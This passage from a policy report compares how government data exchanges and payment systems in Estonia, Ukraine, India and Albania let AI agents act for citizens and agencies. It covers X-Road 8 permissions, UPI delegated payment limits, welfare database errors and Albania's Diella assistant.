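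An agency could also use AI to write the fixed-rule software instead of running an agent on every claim. Programmers could test the software on past cases before using it on new ones. Ordinary automation would then handle more claims, leaving agents with those that involve messy documents or unusual combinations of events.

The objection complicates the evidence for the claim that infrastructure determines where agents can act, but it does not refute the claim, because having no need for an agent is different from being unable to use one. A survey that counted tasks completed by AI agents would record none for Estonia's family benefits, although software there already does most of what the parent's agent was supposed to do.

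### What X-Road 8 changes

X-Road's developers plan to release the first production version of X-Road 8 between 14 and 20 December 2026. The biggest change for agents is in how permissions work. At present, a provider decides whether a particular system may call a service. With X-Road 8, the provider's and recipient's software will be able to negotiate usage agreements that set conditions for access and limit what the recipient may do with the data afterwards (Kivimäki, 2026, *X-Road 8 “Spaceship” is cleared for launch!*).

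For example, the population register might let the benefit agency retrieve a family's address only to process a benefit claim, and require the agency to delete it after the decision. Today such terms belong in a written agreement, which an agent would be unlikely to consult before each query. A machine-readable policy could let the agency's software check the purpose of each query and block those that aren't allowed. Rules about what happens after retrieval are harder to enforce, because the exchange layer can't directly monitor what an agent does with the address once it is in the agency's own system.

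One of the project's challenges, according to Kivimäki's slide deck *X-Road 8 Spaceship Development Activities*, is converting the existing access rules into policies based on the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard format for expressing permissions, prohibitions and duties. A mechanical conversion would presumably keep today's yes-or-no decisions, since the old rules contain nothing about purpose or later use. Providers would have to add those limits to each service.

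X-Road 8 also introduces digital credentials that members can use in negotiations and access decisions. The first proves that an organisation belongs to a particular X-Road network. Kivimäki suggests that others could follow, such as a credential for security servers that pass a scan of their network ports. A register could then refuse to serve a poorly secured agency. Someone could probably design a similar credential for systems that run approved AI agents, though the release does not include one. The membership credential identifies only the organisation, not the agent or the person the agent serves. Estonia's planned agent code is meant to fill that gap.

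A later feature, which the developers call "light context", may matter more to small organisations. It will let a member call some services without running its own security server, if the provider allows it. NIIS has left it out of the first release, but it should be in version 8.1, which Kivimäki says is targeted for the third quarter of 2027. Light context would remove one of the expensive steps for the municipality with the stray cats, or for a small firm whose agent files customs declarations, though both would still need the provider's permission.

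The upgrade lets a country add new kinds of permission to a 25-year-old data exchange without rebuilding its registers. Agencies will not have to change their connected information systems, and security servers running versions 7 and 8 can exchange data with each other, provided that the operator upgrades the central server first. But work began in January 2024, so the first production release will have taken almost three years. The two beta versions left out the new data-sharing features, so members will first see them in the production software. Estonia's agencies may start using them later, since adoption is a separate decision.

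### Ukraine's Trembita and Diia.AI

Ukraine's Trembita is based on the Estonian model. Estonian specialists helped build it with European Union funding, and Cybernetica supplied the technology. According to Veldre, the company had programmed an important part of X-Road's logging. As in Estonia, the registers stay with their owners and exchange data through gateways. Kivimäki's slides list Ukraine among the jurisdictions that work with NIIS.

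The two countries differ more in the online services they offer citizens. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Diia, an app and web portal, in 2020. Ukrainians use it to carry digital identity documents and apply for services, and it draws on official registers through Trembita. In September 2025 the ministry opened a public test version of Diia.AI, an assistant on the portal. The first service it could complete was an income certificate. A logged-in user asks for one in the chat, the assistant submits the request, and the certificate arrives in the user's account.

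An income certificate was a good choice for a first service. The user has already logged in, so the state knows who is asking. The request authorises the action, and the certificate contains recorded facts, so nobody has to exercise judgement. If there is a mistake, the authority can issue another certificate, although a bank may already have relied on the first. The assistant works at level 4 of the access ladder because it makes a request that the state has to answer. But the outcome is close to that of level 2, because the user receives a copy of existing information and nobody's tax or entitlement changes.

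The objection that this is ordinary automation applies here too. Ukrainians could already order the certificate by filling in a form on the portal, so the assistant mainly replaced the form with a conversation. That may help people who do not know which document they need or where to find it. A better test of this than the number of users would be how many requests end with the right certificate and how often the assistant gives wrong advice about a service it cannot complete.

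Diia.AI is also partly an agency's agent and partly a citizen's. The ministry runs it, but it acts at the citizen's request and inside the citizen's account. It therefore does not need the outside connection or separate proof of authority that a private company's agent would need. However, the citizen depends on the state's software to describe the state's services fairly, and cannot easily switch to another agent with the same access.

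Estonia's exchange is well over a decade older than Ukraine's, but Ukraine was first to offer the public an assistant that could complete a service. If infrastructure alone determined where agents can act, Estonia would have been first. Political choice seems to explain the order better. One Ukrainian ministry controlled the portal and wanted an agent on it, while Bürokratt's developers had to work across many agencies' websites and chose to move cautiously. Estonia may also have had less to gain, because it had already automated some of the obvious candidates. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because it rests on one simple Ukrainian service.

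The Ukrainian ministry could add a chat assistant fairly quickly because the login, the certificate service and the connections to the registers were already there. By then, Diia had been running for more than five years, and Trembita for longer. Political will explains why the assistant appeared in Ukraine in 2025, but the ministry had to pick its first task from the services that earlier governments and engineers had already connected.

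## India: identity, payment and consent interfaces

India has several national interfaces, collectively called India Stack, rather than a single exchange like X-Road. Each interface does one job for government bodies and private companies alike. An organisation can connect to one without the others, and each has its own rules about who may use it.

| Interface | What a call returns or changes | Who may make it | Level on the access ladder |
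|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar authentication | "Yes" or "no": whether a fingerprint, face, one-time code or personal details match an identity number | Government bodies, banks, telecoms operators and other approved organisations | 2 |
| Aadhaar e-KYC ("know your customer") | Name, date of birth, gender, address and photograph | Approved organisations with a further licence | 2 |
| DigiLocker | A signed copy of an official document | Registered organisations, with the holder's consent | 2 |
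| Account Aggregator | Bank statements and other financial records | Firms under a financial regulator, with the customer's consent | 2 |
| Unified Payments Interface (UPI) | Moves money between accounts | Banks, and payment apps that work through them | 5 |

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) has issued Aadhaar identity numbers to more than a billion people. To authenticate a customer, a bank typically sends UIDAI the customer's Aadhaar number and a code that UIDAI has just texted to their phone. The reply confirms that the code matches the Aadhaar number, but the bank can't tell from it whether the customer typed the code or read it out to an AI agent.

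The law on who may request Aadhaar authentication has changed more than the interface for requesting it. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for government subsidies but struck down a provision that let private companies demand authentication by contract. The following year Parliament allowed banks and telecoms operators to use it again with the customer's agreement, and in January 2025 the government issued rules under which other companies can apply for approval. A company could therefore lose access and regain it years later without anyone rebuilding the identity system.

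DigiLocker lets people share documents such as driving licences and school certificates. With the user's consent, a university can retrieve a certificate directly from the examination board's records, and this copy has the same legal standing as the original. But the university cannot correct the record. If a birth certificate misspells a child's name, DigiLocker will deliver the misspelled version, and the parent has to ask the registrar to fix it.

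An agent helping a parent claim child benefit could in principle use these interfaces to help prove the parent's identity and to supply the birth certificate. But the department that runs the scheme receives and decides the claim, and India Stack has no standard interface for either step.

### The consent artefact

The Account Aggregator system lets people share financial records that one institution holds with another. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, wrote the rules in 2016, and the system began operating in 2021. Suppose that a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of bank statements:

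1. The lender sends a request to an account aggregator, a licensed company that manages consent.
2. The shopkeeper reads the request in the aggregator's app and approves it.
3. The aggregator creates a consent artefact, a digitally signed file that sets out what the shopkeeper agreed to.
4. The lender asks for the statements under that artefact.
5. The shopkeeper's bank checks the signature and the terms, then sends the statements in encrypted form. They pass through the aggregator, which cannot read them.

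The technical standard comes from ReBIT, the central bank's technology subsidiary. The standard's main fields fit the loan well but would not cover everything needed to authorise an action.

| Field | In the loan application | What an action would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The shopkeeper, the bank, the lender and the aggregator | The agent, and whoever receives the payment or request |
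| Data | Which accounts, which kinds of information and which dates | The exact change, such as a new address or an amount |
| Purpose | A code and a short description | A test of whether a particular action serves that purpose |
| Permitted use | View, store, query or stream the data | Submit, change, cancel or pay |
| Duration | When consent starts and ends, and how long the lender may keep the data | A total limit on what the agent may do in that time |
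| Frequency | Once, or so many times a month | A rule to stop a repeated request from taking effect twice |
| Status | Active, paused, revoked or expired | What happens to actions already under way |

The difference is clearest when an action is repeated by mistake. A lender that retrieves the same statement twice just has a spare copy, but a payment made twice costs someone money.

Revoking consent also works better for reading data than for taking actions. A shopkeeper who withdraws consent stops the lender from collecting next month's statement, which is usually what the shopkeeper wants. The lender still has the old statements, though, and the shopkeeper has to trust it to delete them on time. If an agent has already filed a tax return, withdrawing consent does not undo the filing.

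The list of permitted parties also excludes most personal agents. Under the 2016 rules, only an organisation registered with a financial regulator could receive the data. A bank could use an agent to read the shopkeeper's statements, but the shopkeeper's own agent could not join the system as a recipient. A state welfare department that wanted to check a claimant's income could not join as a recipient either.

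Designers could add the missing fields. An artefact that named an agent, a payee, an amount and a monthly total would be a reasonable way to authorise payments, and UPI already has several similar features.

### Paying within limits set in advance

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) launched UPI in 2016. According to NPCI data in Seth (2026), *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, UPI processed 24.51 billion transactions worth ₹29.82 trillion in August 2026, an average of about ₹1,200 each. The payer normally approves a transaction by entering a PIN. An agent that had to stop for a PIN every time could prepare payments but not complete them, so its ability to act alone depends on how far a person can approve payments in advance.

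| | Recurring mandate | UPI Circle for software | Reserve Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can receive money | The merchant in the mandate | Merchants in India | One merchant |
| Limit per payment | ₹15,000 without further authentication; ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills | ₹5,000 | Whatever remains of the reserved amount |
| Overall limit | The customer can cap each payment when amounts vary | ₹15,000 a month for each device or software profile | ₹10,000 |
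| How long it lasts | A period stated in the mandate | Until withdrawal, or six months without use | Up to 90 days |

A recurring mandate suits a subscription or an electricity bill. RBI's *Digital Payments* (2026) consolidated the central bank's rules for these mandates in April. The customer must pass an additional authentication check to register the mandate and to approve the first payment, though one check can cover both. Before most later payments, the bank or other issuer must tell the customer the merchant, amount and time at least 24 hours ahead. The customer can then opt out of that payment or withdraw the whole mandate.

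UPI Circle is more flexible. It began as a way for an account holder to let a relative or employee pay from the account. AMLEGALS explains that under full delegation, the other person can complete payments without immediate approval, up to ₹5,000 each and ₹15,000 a month. *BHIM Goes Live With UPI Circle Full Delegation* (FinTech BizNews, 2025) reports that NPCI's subsidiary added this option to its BHIM payment app in November 2025 and let users set an expiry date up to five years away.

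On 8 October 2025 NPCI extended UPI Circle to devices and software. *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a note by the law firm Khaitan & Co, sets out the conditions. The account holder links the software through two-factor authentication, with both devices close together, and can spend no more than ₹5,000 through it in the first 24 hours. The software can pay merchants but not other people, and it cannot make payments abroad. The account holder's bank must check the identifiers of the device and the user before releasing any money.

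This arrangement handles identity better than Aadhaar does. Oracle's *UPI Circle*, a guide to the company's banking software, lists a message that adds, changes or removes a delegation, and a payment message that marks the sender as a delegate. Together with the device check, these messages let a bank distinguish the software's payments from the account holder's.

Reserve Pay lets a user reserve an amount with a merchant and make multiple payments from it, according to NPCI's *Brand Guideline RESERVE PAY*. The user enters a PIN once, and the merchant can then collect the exact price of each order until the money runs out or the reservation expires. Indian payments company Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* gives the current limits as ₹10,000 (about $105) and 90 days. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay FAQs* adds that banks currently allow only one such mandate per user.

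Suppose a grocery agent malfunctions and keeps ordering rice. With Reserve Pay, it could spend at most ₹10,000, all at the same shop. With a UPI Circle delegation, it could spend at many shops, but at most ₹5,000 on the first day and ₹15,000 in a month. An account holder who linked the maximum of five devices or software profiles could have ₹75,000 a month at risk.

These limits cap the loss from an agent's mistake but don't prevent the mistake. An agent that spends ₹4,900 on the wrong medicine has stayed within its authority as far as the bank can tell. Dubey, in *UPI on Internet of Things*, expects disputes over whether the software exceeded its delegation or misread what the user wanted, and notes that liability stays with the account holder. The limits are still useful because they let a person decide how much to risk before knowing how reliable the agent is.

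### Pilots since 2025

The day after the October circular allowed software to act as a delegate, Razorpay (2025) announced a public pilot of agent payments with NPCI and OpenAI, in which people could shop through ChatGPT. The online grocer BigBasket was among the first merchants, and Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank provided the banking services. A user could ask for the ingredients of a Thai curry for four, look at the products ChatGPT found and place the order with a single confirmation.

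In February 2026, Razorpay (2026) announced a similar pilot with Anthropic's Claude that let a small group of users order meals and groceries from Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto and pay through Reserve Pay. If a bank allowed only one mandate per user, its customers could not have reserved money with all three companies at once.

In the examples from both pilots, a person generally confirms the order before the agent completes it. The pilots remove the PIN prompt and the switch between apps, but the person still has to catch a wrong order. Razorpay's announcements give no figures for completed orders, mistakes or refunds, so they show that the connection works but not how well the agents shop.

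NPCI intended to go further with a common protocol for registering agents, verifying them and checking their authority. The system would let agents make small payments without approval for each one, according to a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle on 1 September 2026 (*India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*). *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) says it would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay and add rules set by the customer, audit trails and a liability framework.

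NPCI had scheduled the launch for 10 September at a conference in Mumbai, but told the industry late the evening before that it was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five people aware of the decision, who said NPCI was waiting for clearance from the central bank. Two of them expected NPCI to spend the next few months addressing concerns about agent payments before seeking approval again. Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026) reported that in late October, executives from Visa, Amazon Pay and the payments company Juspay were still calling for clear rules on authorisation, authentication and liability.

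In the meantime, companies that want to offer agent payments must work within the existing rules, which for UPI Circle allow only devices and software that NPCI has approved. Khaitan & Co noted in November 2025 that NPCI had yet to publish a list. After the feature launched in January 2026, Dubey found it still unclear which products would qualify. The banks and apps that connect the software must also assess its security, register its user and offer a way to resolve disputes online.

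The central bank has also tightened the rules for digital payments in general. In November 2026 it issued a consolidated cybersecurity rulebook for non-bank payment operators. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) links the rulebook to weaknesses that AI exposes. On 23 November the bank published draft rules that would let customers set their own limits on payment channels and use a "stop switch" to block outgoing payments. Comments are open until 14 December.

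The stop switch would block new mandates but leave existing recurring ones running, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). The April framework also exempts mandate payments from other limits the customer sets. Someone whose agent had signed them up for an unwanted subscription could press the switch and still be charged the following month, unless they also found and cancelled the mandate.

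India's experience with agent payments suggests that existing infrastructure does not fully determine where agents can act. UPI could already carry the payments, and the new protocol would not change UPI's underlying system. The remaining obstacle is regulatory approval, which could come in months or not at all. Infrastructure does help explain why India's agents began with groceries, because a company could serve customers across the country by connecting one chatbot to one payment network.

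### Welfare and land

Welfare and land administration are much harder to open to agents in this way because each of India's 28 states runs its own land records and many of its own benefits. Even for subsidised food, which a national law guarantees, the states decide which households qualify and issue the ration cards. An agent that could apply for a card in one state might find that another uses a different form, requires different evidence and has no API.

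A payment also involves less judgement than a ration card application. The bank checks the authorisation and the balance, then moves the money. Before a state issues a ration card, somebody may have to establish who lives in the household, what they earn and whether they own a car. An agent can gather documents through DigiLocker and perhaps fill in the state's web form, but then has to wait for an official. The application is therefore at level 1 of the access ladder in many places, although the family's identity and bank account are available at higher levels.

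Collecting food from a ration shop often requires a person too. Many shops scan a household member's fingerprint and send it to Aadhaar for authentication, and no mandate allows an AI agent to supply the fingerprint instead.

Land records are often easy to view online, but changing the owner requires a legal process. The Registration Act of 1908 relies on the parties, or people with power of attorney, appearing before a registering officer. In 2025 the central government published a draft law that would allow electronic registration. Even with such a law, states would have to deal with outdated or disputed records. Registering a sale does not guarantee that the seller owned the land, so an agent could complete every step correctly and still leave the buyer with a worthless claim.

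### When linked records cut people off

The cases below show what happened when Indian officials relied on linked databases to decide who receives benefits. None involved an AI agent, but an agency's agent would use the same records and could act on an error before an official noticed it.

Some people lose benefits because the identity check fails. In March 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that authentication for government services succeeded 88% of the time. The figure is old, UIDAI has since added face recognition, and a person who fails once can succeed on a second try. UIDAI argued that a failed check need not deny anyone a benefit, because agencies must provide another way to confirm identity. But this fallback only works if the shopkeeper doing the check knows about it and agrees to use it.

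*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a large randomised experiment on biometric authentication for subsidised food in Jharkhand. Requiring authentication did not by itself reduce the amount of food that went missing, but it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number. When the state later began using the transaction data to decide how much grain to send to shops, losses to corruption fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that legitimate recipients received. Governments therefore have a reason to want these checks, but much of the harm falls on poor families.

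Other people pass the identity check but lose their benefits because software matches them to somebody else's records. Telangana's Samagra Vedika system combines records from many government departments into a profile of each resident. Where the databases have no shared identity number, it compares details such as names and addresses to estimate whether two entries belong to the same person. Officials can then check the profiles for signs that a family is too wealthy for a benefit. In one case, the system matched a rickshaw puller to a car owner with a similar name, and the rickshaw puller's family went without subsidised food.

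Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024) investigated Samagra Vedika for Al Jazeera in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana*. Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The government initially described these as fraudulent claims and said that removing them had saved large sums. The totals include cancellations unrelated to Samagra Vedika, and many of the households were probably ineligible.

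In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck the cancelled cards through home visits. The state received 491,899 applications for a recheck. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%, while 286,165 were still waiting. The approval rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for all the cancellations, because people with a good case had more reason to apply and some eligible families may never have heard about the review.

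Haryana's errors appear to have been much more frequent. The same reporters found that the state had stopped the old-age pensions of 63,353 people on the basis of its family database, and that 44,050 of them, about 70%, were eligible. Some had lost their pensions because the records listed them as dead, and pensioners had to prove to officials that they were alive. The state government said it had corrected most of the records and restored the payments.

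A family that loses its ration card can complain to the district grievance officer and then to the state food commission, both of which the national food law requires. Telangana cancelled families' cards without warning them first, and it took a Supreme Court case to bring about a general review. A state could copy a simpler protection from the payment rules, under which a bank must warn a customer at least 24 hours before it collects a monthly subscription, and the customer can refuse.

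## Albania: a single service portal and an AI "minister"

Albania sends nearly all applications for public services through one website, e-Albania, whereas India's states run many of their own services. A single agency operates the website and the platform that links the government's databases. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the website's chat assistant, Diella, the title of minister and promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. The case helps show how much a political decision can enable an AI agent to do when the systems it needs are only partly in place.

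### How e-Albania handles a request

*Vendim Nr. 1147* (Këshilli i Ministrave, 2020), a decision of Albania's Council of Ministers, sets the portal's rules. It requires every public institution to offer its online services through e-Albania and makes the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) responsible for running and securing both the portal and the interoperability platform, which exchanges data between registers.

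Users register with a personal or business identification number, and the platform checks their details against the civil register, the business register or the tax system. One username and password then gives access to every service. When users open an application form, the platform fills in what the registers already contain. In a presentation on the portal, Binaj counted about 1,230 electronic services and reported that 63% of the data in application forms came automatically from 58 registers. Users type the rest, submit the form and receive an application number.

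If a certificate only repeats what a register contains, the portal can produce and seal it immediately, without an official's help. Albania gave electronic seals, an organisation's equivalent of a signature, legal force in 2017. They show which body issued a document and that nobody has altered it since.

Other applications go to an official, who has to assemble the file. According to *Performanca e ofrimit të shërbimeve online* (2023), an audit by Albania's supreme audit institution, Kontrolli i Lartë i Shtetit, officials either download sealed documents from e-Albania or request them from other institutions through a separate document system. Officials now do on screen much the same job that citizens did when they carried papers between offices. An agency's AI agent could probably take over some of this work, but the auditors found that institutions use different technical standards and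 communication protocols, which makes it hard for their systems to exchange data.

### Online applications and automatic decisions

According to the auditors, 95% of services to citizens have been available only online since 1 May 2022. This figure counts services that people apply for through the portal, regardless of how their applications are then processed, so it does not measure automation. The Council of Ministers' decision sorts electronic services into four levels, and even the highest does not require software to decide anything.

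| Level in Albania's rules | What the user can do online | Level on the access ladder for a citizen's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read about the service | 0 |
| 2 | Download a form to hand in on paper | 0 |
| 3 | Complete and send the application | 1 |
| 4 | Also receive the reply | 1 |

Albania's levels describe a person using a website, so a service can be at the top of Albania's scale and near the bottom of the access ladder unless AKSHI also lets outside software submit applications. Albanian Times' *Albania expands digital public services* reports that businesses applying to register receive the decision electronically within a day. Either a program or an official with a manageable workload could meet that deadline, so the speed of the reply does not show which of them decided.

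The portal has one formal way for someone else to act for a citizen. Under the 2020 decision, AKSHI must provide a module that lets officials use e-Albania's services for a citizen who consents. The auditors report that older people and others who cannot use the portal turn instead to private offices and stationery shops, and hand over sensitive personal data to them. A commercial AI agent could offer the same help at lower cost, with the same risk to privacy, and customers might share their passwords with it. A law on electronic identification was still pending when SCAN TV's *Albania exceeds expectations in digitalization* reported on the portal's 2025 results.

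### The 2022 cyberattack

On 15 July 2022, within three months of Albania closing most of its counters, hackers attacked the government's network. The closures had left people reliant on e-Albania, which AKSHI temporarily shut down along with other government websites to contain the damage. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later attributed the attack to Iranian state hackers. The agencies found that the attackers had been inside the network for about 14 months and had used software that encrypts files and wipes disks. Iran denied responsibility.

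Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September. Rama said that day that the systems were working again and that the attackers had not permanently destroyed any data. Within days, a second attack disrupted the police system that records border crossings. The Media and Information Agency's *Albania Making Rapid Progress in Modernizing Public Administration Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)* quotes Rama as saying there were 63 serious attacks in 2023.

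During the July shutdown, people who had nothing to do with the original breach could not get the certificates they needed for a job or a bank loan online, and the government had already removed the offline alternative for most services. An agent working through e-Albania would have stopped too, however well its developers had built it. Estonia's separately run gateways reduce this risk because an attack on one need not stop the others, but an attacker could still target the shared components or a register that many services need.

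Central control also has an advantage, because AKSHI ran the portal and could close it quickly. It could presumably stop a malfunctioning agent the same way. But if the only way to stop one agent is to close 1,230 services, officials will hesitate to do it. A state that relies on one portal needs a way to shut off each agent separately and a way to provide services when the portal is down, such as a counter with authority to issue urgent documents.

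Ordinary faults also matter. Infopasqyra's *E-Albania jo-funksionale, probleme me shërbimet dixhitale* describes recurring failures in 2026, including a tax platform so unreliable that businesses had to keep checking whether it was working. The government had allocated 20.1 billion lek, more than €200 million, to digital government in 2025. A person who finds the platform down can try again later, but an agent needs instructions for handling the outage, or it may miss a deadline or submit an invoice twice.

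### Diella becomes a minister

AKSHI developed Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models, and launched it on 19 January 2025 as e-Albania's virtual assistant. At first, people typed questions and Diella directed them to the right service. A later version added speech and an animated woman in traditional dress.

According to the Albanian Government's page about Diella, the assistant had recorded 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. There was one sealed document for every 27 interactions, so most interactions probably provided only information or were left unfinished. SCAN TV reports that e-Albania provided 17 million services in 2025. The sealed documents equal about 0.2% of that total, although Diella's count stops in September.

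Rama presented Diella as a member of his next cabinet at a Socialist Party meeting on 11 September 2025. The president's decree of 12 September was much narrower than that announcement. It appointed Rama as prime minister, and Article 2, which AI World quotes in English, made him responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. The presidency said the article gave the prime minister "a specific function", according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*.

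Three days later the president appointed 16 ministers, and Diella was not among them. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* attributes the omission to Article 2. The government's website nevertheless calls Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told the German broadcaster DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, because a minister must be a physical person accountable to citizens.

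The decree therefore makes a human responsible for Diella and gives the software no power to sign anything as a minister. The institution that provides a service is responsible for its documents, and Albania's rules require it to issue them with an electronic signature or seal. E-Albania's existing systems continued to produce the documents that people obtained through Diella. The assistant's seal on a certificate can show where the file came from, but not that Diella judged whether the applicant should have it.

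Diella's access to data is harder to establish. The interoperability platform connects dozens of systems, but an assistant on the portal does not automatically have access to all of them. It might query the registers itself or only pass requests to a service that does. The difference matters for security, because someone could trick an assistant that can query the civil register freely into disclosing another person's records. DW found that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision since the system's debut as minister. An expert interviewed by DW called Diella "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system".

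"Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" Rama said at the launch of a platform for start-ups, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. He added that the assistant's purpose was to process data and give answers faster than people can. This role is much more modest than the one originally announced, but it matches what the government has documented.

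### The procurement plan in late 2026

In a public tender, an agency specifies what it needs, sets a maximum price, invites bids, checks that the bidders qualify, compares their offers and chooses a winner. Losing bidders can then complain. Software could help with each of these steps, but a mistake in comparing offers has very different consequences from a mistake in formatting the invitation.

In September 2026, a year after Diella's promotion, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that she was speaking at the signing of a six-month agreement for UNOPS, the United Nations agency for procurement and project services, to support Albania's central purchasing body.

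On 17 November the government presented a new model in which this body plans and carries out purchases for ministries and other institutions. 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella introduced the model in a video message. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* quotes Rama as saying that Albania was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella had been announced fourteen months earlier as a minister who would clean up tenders, but work on the software it would need was only beginning.

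The first planned benefit is that businesses would no longer have to collect certificates from various offices before they can bid. Diella would instead open a virtual file for each business with information from more than 40 public registers. This resembles the automatic forms on e-Albania, and the existing connections should make it easier to build. It would also make errors in those registers more serious, as linked records did in Telangana. If a tax record wrongly showed a debt, a company might be unable to bid on any contract until somebody corrected the record.

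Rama's other plans go further. He said Diella would supervise drafting technical specifications, calculating maximum prices, and examining and evaluating bids. In its summary of the event, the government added that humans will still make the decisions. Both can be true if Diella prepares or checks each step and an official approves the result. But the government has not yet explained what happens when the official disagrees with Diella, or how much of the file the official must read before signing.

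Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes Rama as saying that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella and handle a series of procurement processes. He hopes that once the two assistants handle the process better, people will accept that the winners deserved to win, and losing bidders will be able to check the records page by page. Access to the records could be the most valuable part of the plan, and it does not depend on AI. The government could publish complete tender files now, apart from trade secrets and security information.

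Rama also cited figures to show that procurement had already improved. Procedures without a prior public notice, in which an agency negotiates directly with a supplier, fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, changes in law and administration achieved a great deal before Diella had any part in tenders. But the figures don't measure whether bidders genuinely competed, because a rigged tender with three bidders counts as competitive.

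*AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy brief for the European Movement in Albania, argues that the government's ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations for using AI safely. The timetable supports her view of the technical foundations. It is harder to judge whether the legal and institutional ones will be ready by autumn 2027, although the government approved further changes to the procurement law shortly before the November presentation.

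### The investigation into AKSHI

AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is at the centre of a case about rigged tenders. In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, announced that AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that senior officials helped a criminal group to control the agency's contracts.

Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that SPAK has investigated 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million. According to prosecutors, the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. They also allege that a businessman was held captive to make him drop a challenge.

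No court has ruled on whether these accusations are true. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), summarising work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in mid-August that the two officials faced charges but prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. Police arrested the last fugitive in the case on 26 August. A special court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeal court overturned part of what SPAK had requested. Such orders preserve property during an investigation and do not establish guilt.

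No one has alleged that the group rigged Diella's development, which IntelliNews reports was not among the suspect tenders. No one has produced evidence that the accused officials interfered with Diella's answers either.

*Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin* reports that Rama responded to the accusations by saying "we have to wait and see". In Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, the academic Hoxhaj points out in the government's favour that it has not interfered with the investigation. The government has also said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. This commitment is useful, but it requires an auditor who does not depend on AKSHI for access to the records.

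Independent control is needed whatever the outcome of the case. IDM's *PAR Monitor Report Albania Service Delivery and Digitalisation 2024/2025* (2025) notes that AKSHI combines policy supervision with operational control. If Diella evaluated bids for an AKSHI contract, AKSHI would be both the customer and the operator of the evaluator. State auditors also reported in 2023 that 40% of AKSHI's posts were vacant and that some of its units had no staff. Even an honest agency with those shortages could struggle to supervise an AI system that takes part in tenders.

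The allegations also suggest a limit to what any procurement agent could detect. If a competitor withdraws a complaint after a threat, the official record may contain only the withdrawal. Software may help investigators by flagging a supplier that wins unusually often or a price that looks too high, but it cannot detect a threat that nobody reports. Some of AKSHI's tenders were state secrets, so an agent that worked only from public registers would have missed much of the evidence.

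### Diella on the access ladder

Diella's portal work and procurement work belong at different levels of the access ladder. The placements for procurement in 2027 are based on the government's plans and on the assumption that officials will still make the decisions in practice.

| Task | Late 2026 | Planned for procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about services | Works; needs no access to personal records | Not applicable |
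| Obtain a sealed document for a user | At most level 4, with a result close to level 2 | Not applicable |
| Collect a bidder's records | No documented access | Level 2 |
| Draft specifications and calculate a maximum price | No documented access | Level 3 |
| Evaluate bids | No documented access | Level 3 |
| Award a contract | Officials decide | Officials decide |

The document service could be at level 4 if Diella submits the request itself, or lower if it only takes the user to the right page. Either way, as with Ukraine's Diia.AI, the user receives a copy of existing information that the portal could already provide.

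This supports the claim that existing infrastructure determines where agents can act. Rama could make Diella a minister within days but could not give it a working procurement system. Politics looks like the weaker explanation, because Diella still has no documented role in tenders more than a year after the decision, and even the government's target allows two years.

The delay may also have other causes. Albania already had an electronic procurement system, and a government in a hurry might have connected an assistant to it for a limited task such as checking bidders' documents. AKSHI lost its leaders in the investigation, and reforms linked to joining the European Union may have given officials reason to wait for new rules. Faster engineering would not have put Diella in charge of awarding contracts either, because the government now intends people to keep that power.

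In autumn 2027, it should be easier to tell whether Diella is limited by missing infrastructure or by law and politics. If the new system accepts evaluations from software but officials still have to approve every award, the remaining limit will be legal or political. If the system is late and Diella is still answering questions on e-Albania, missing infrastructure will be a better explanation, although the government would then have to show that it had seriously tried to build it.

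## Systems without an API: agents that use websites

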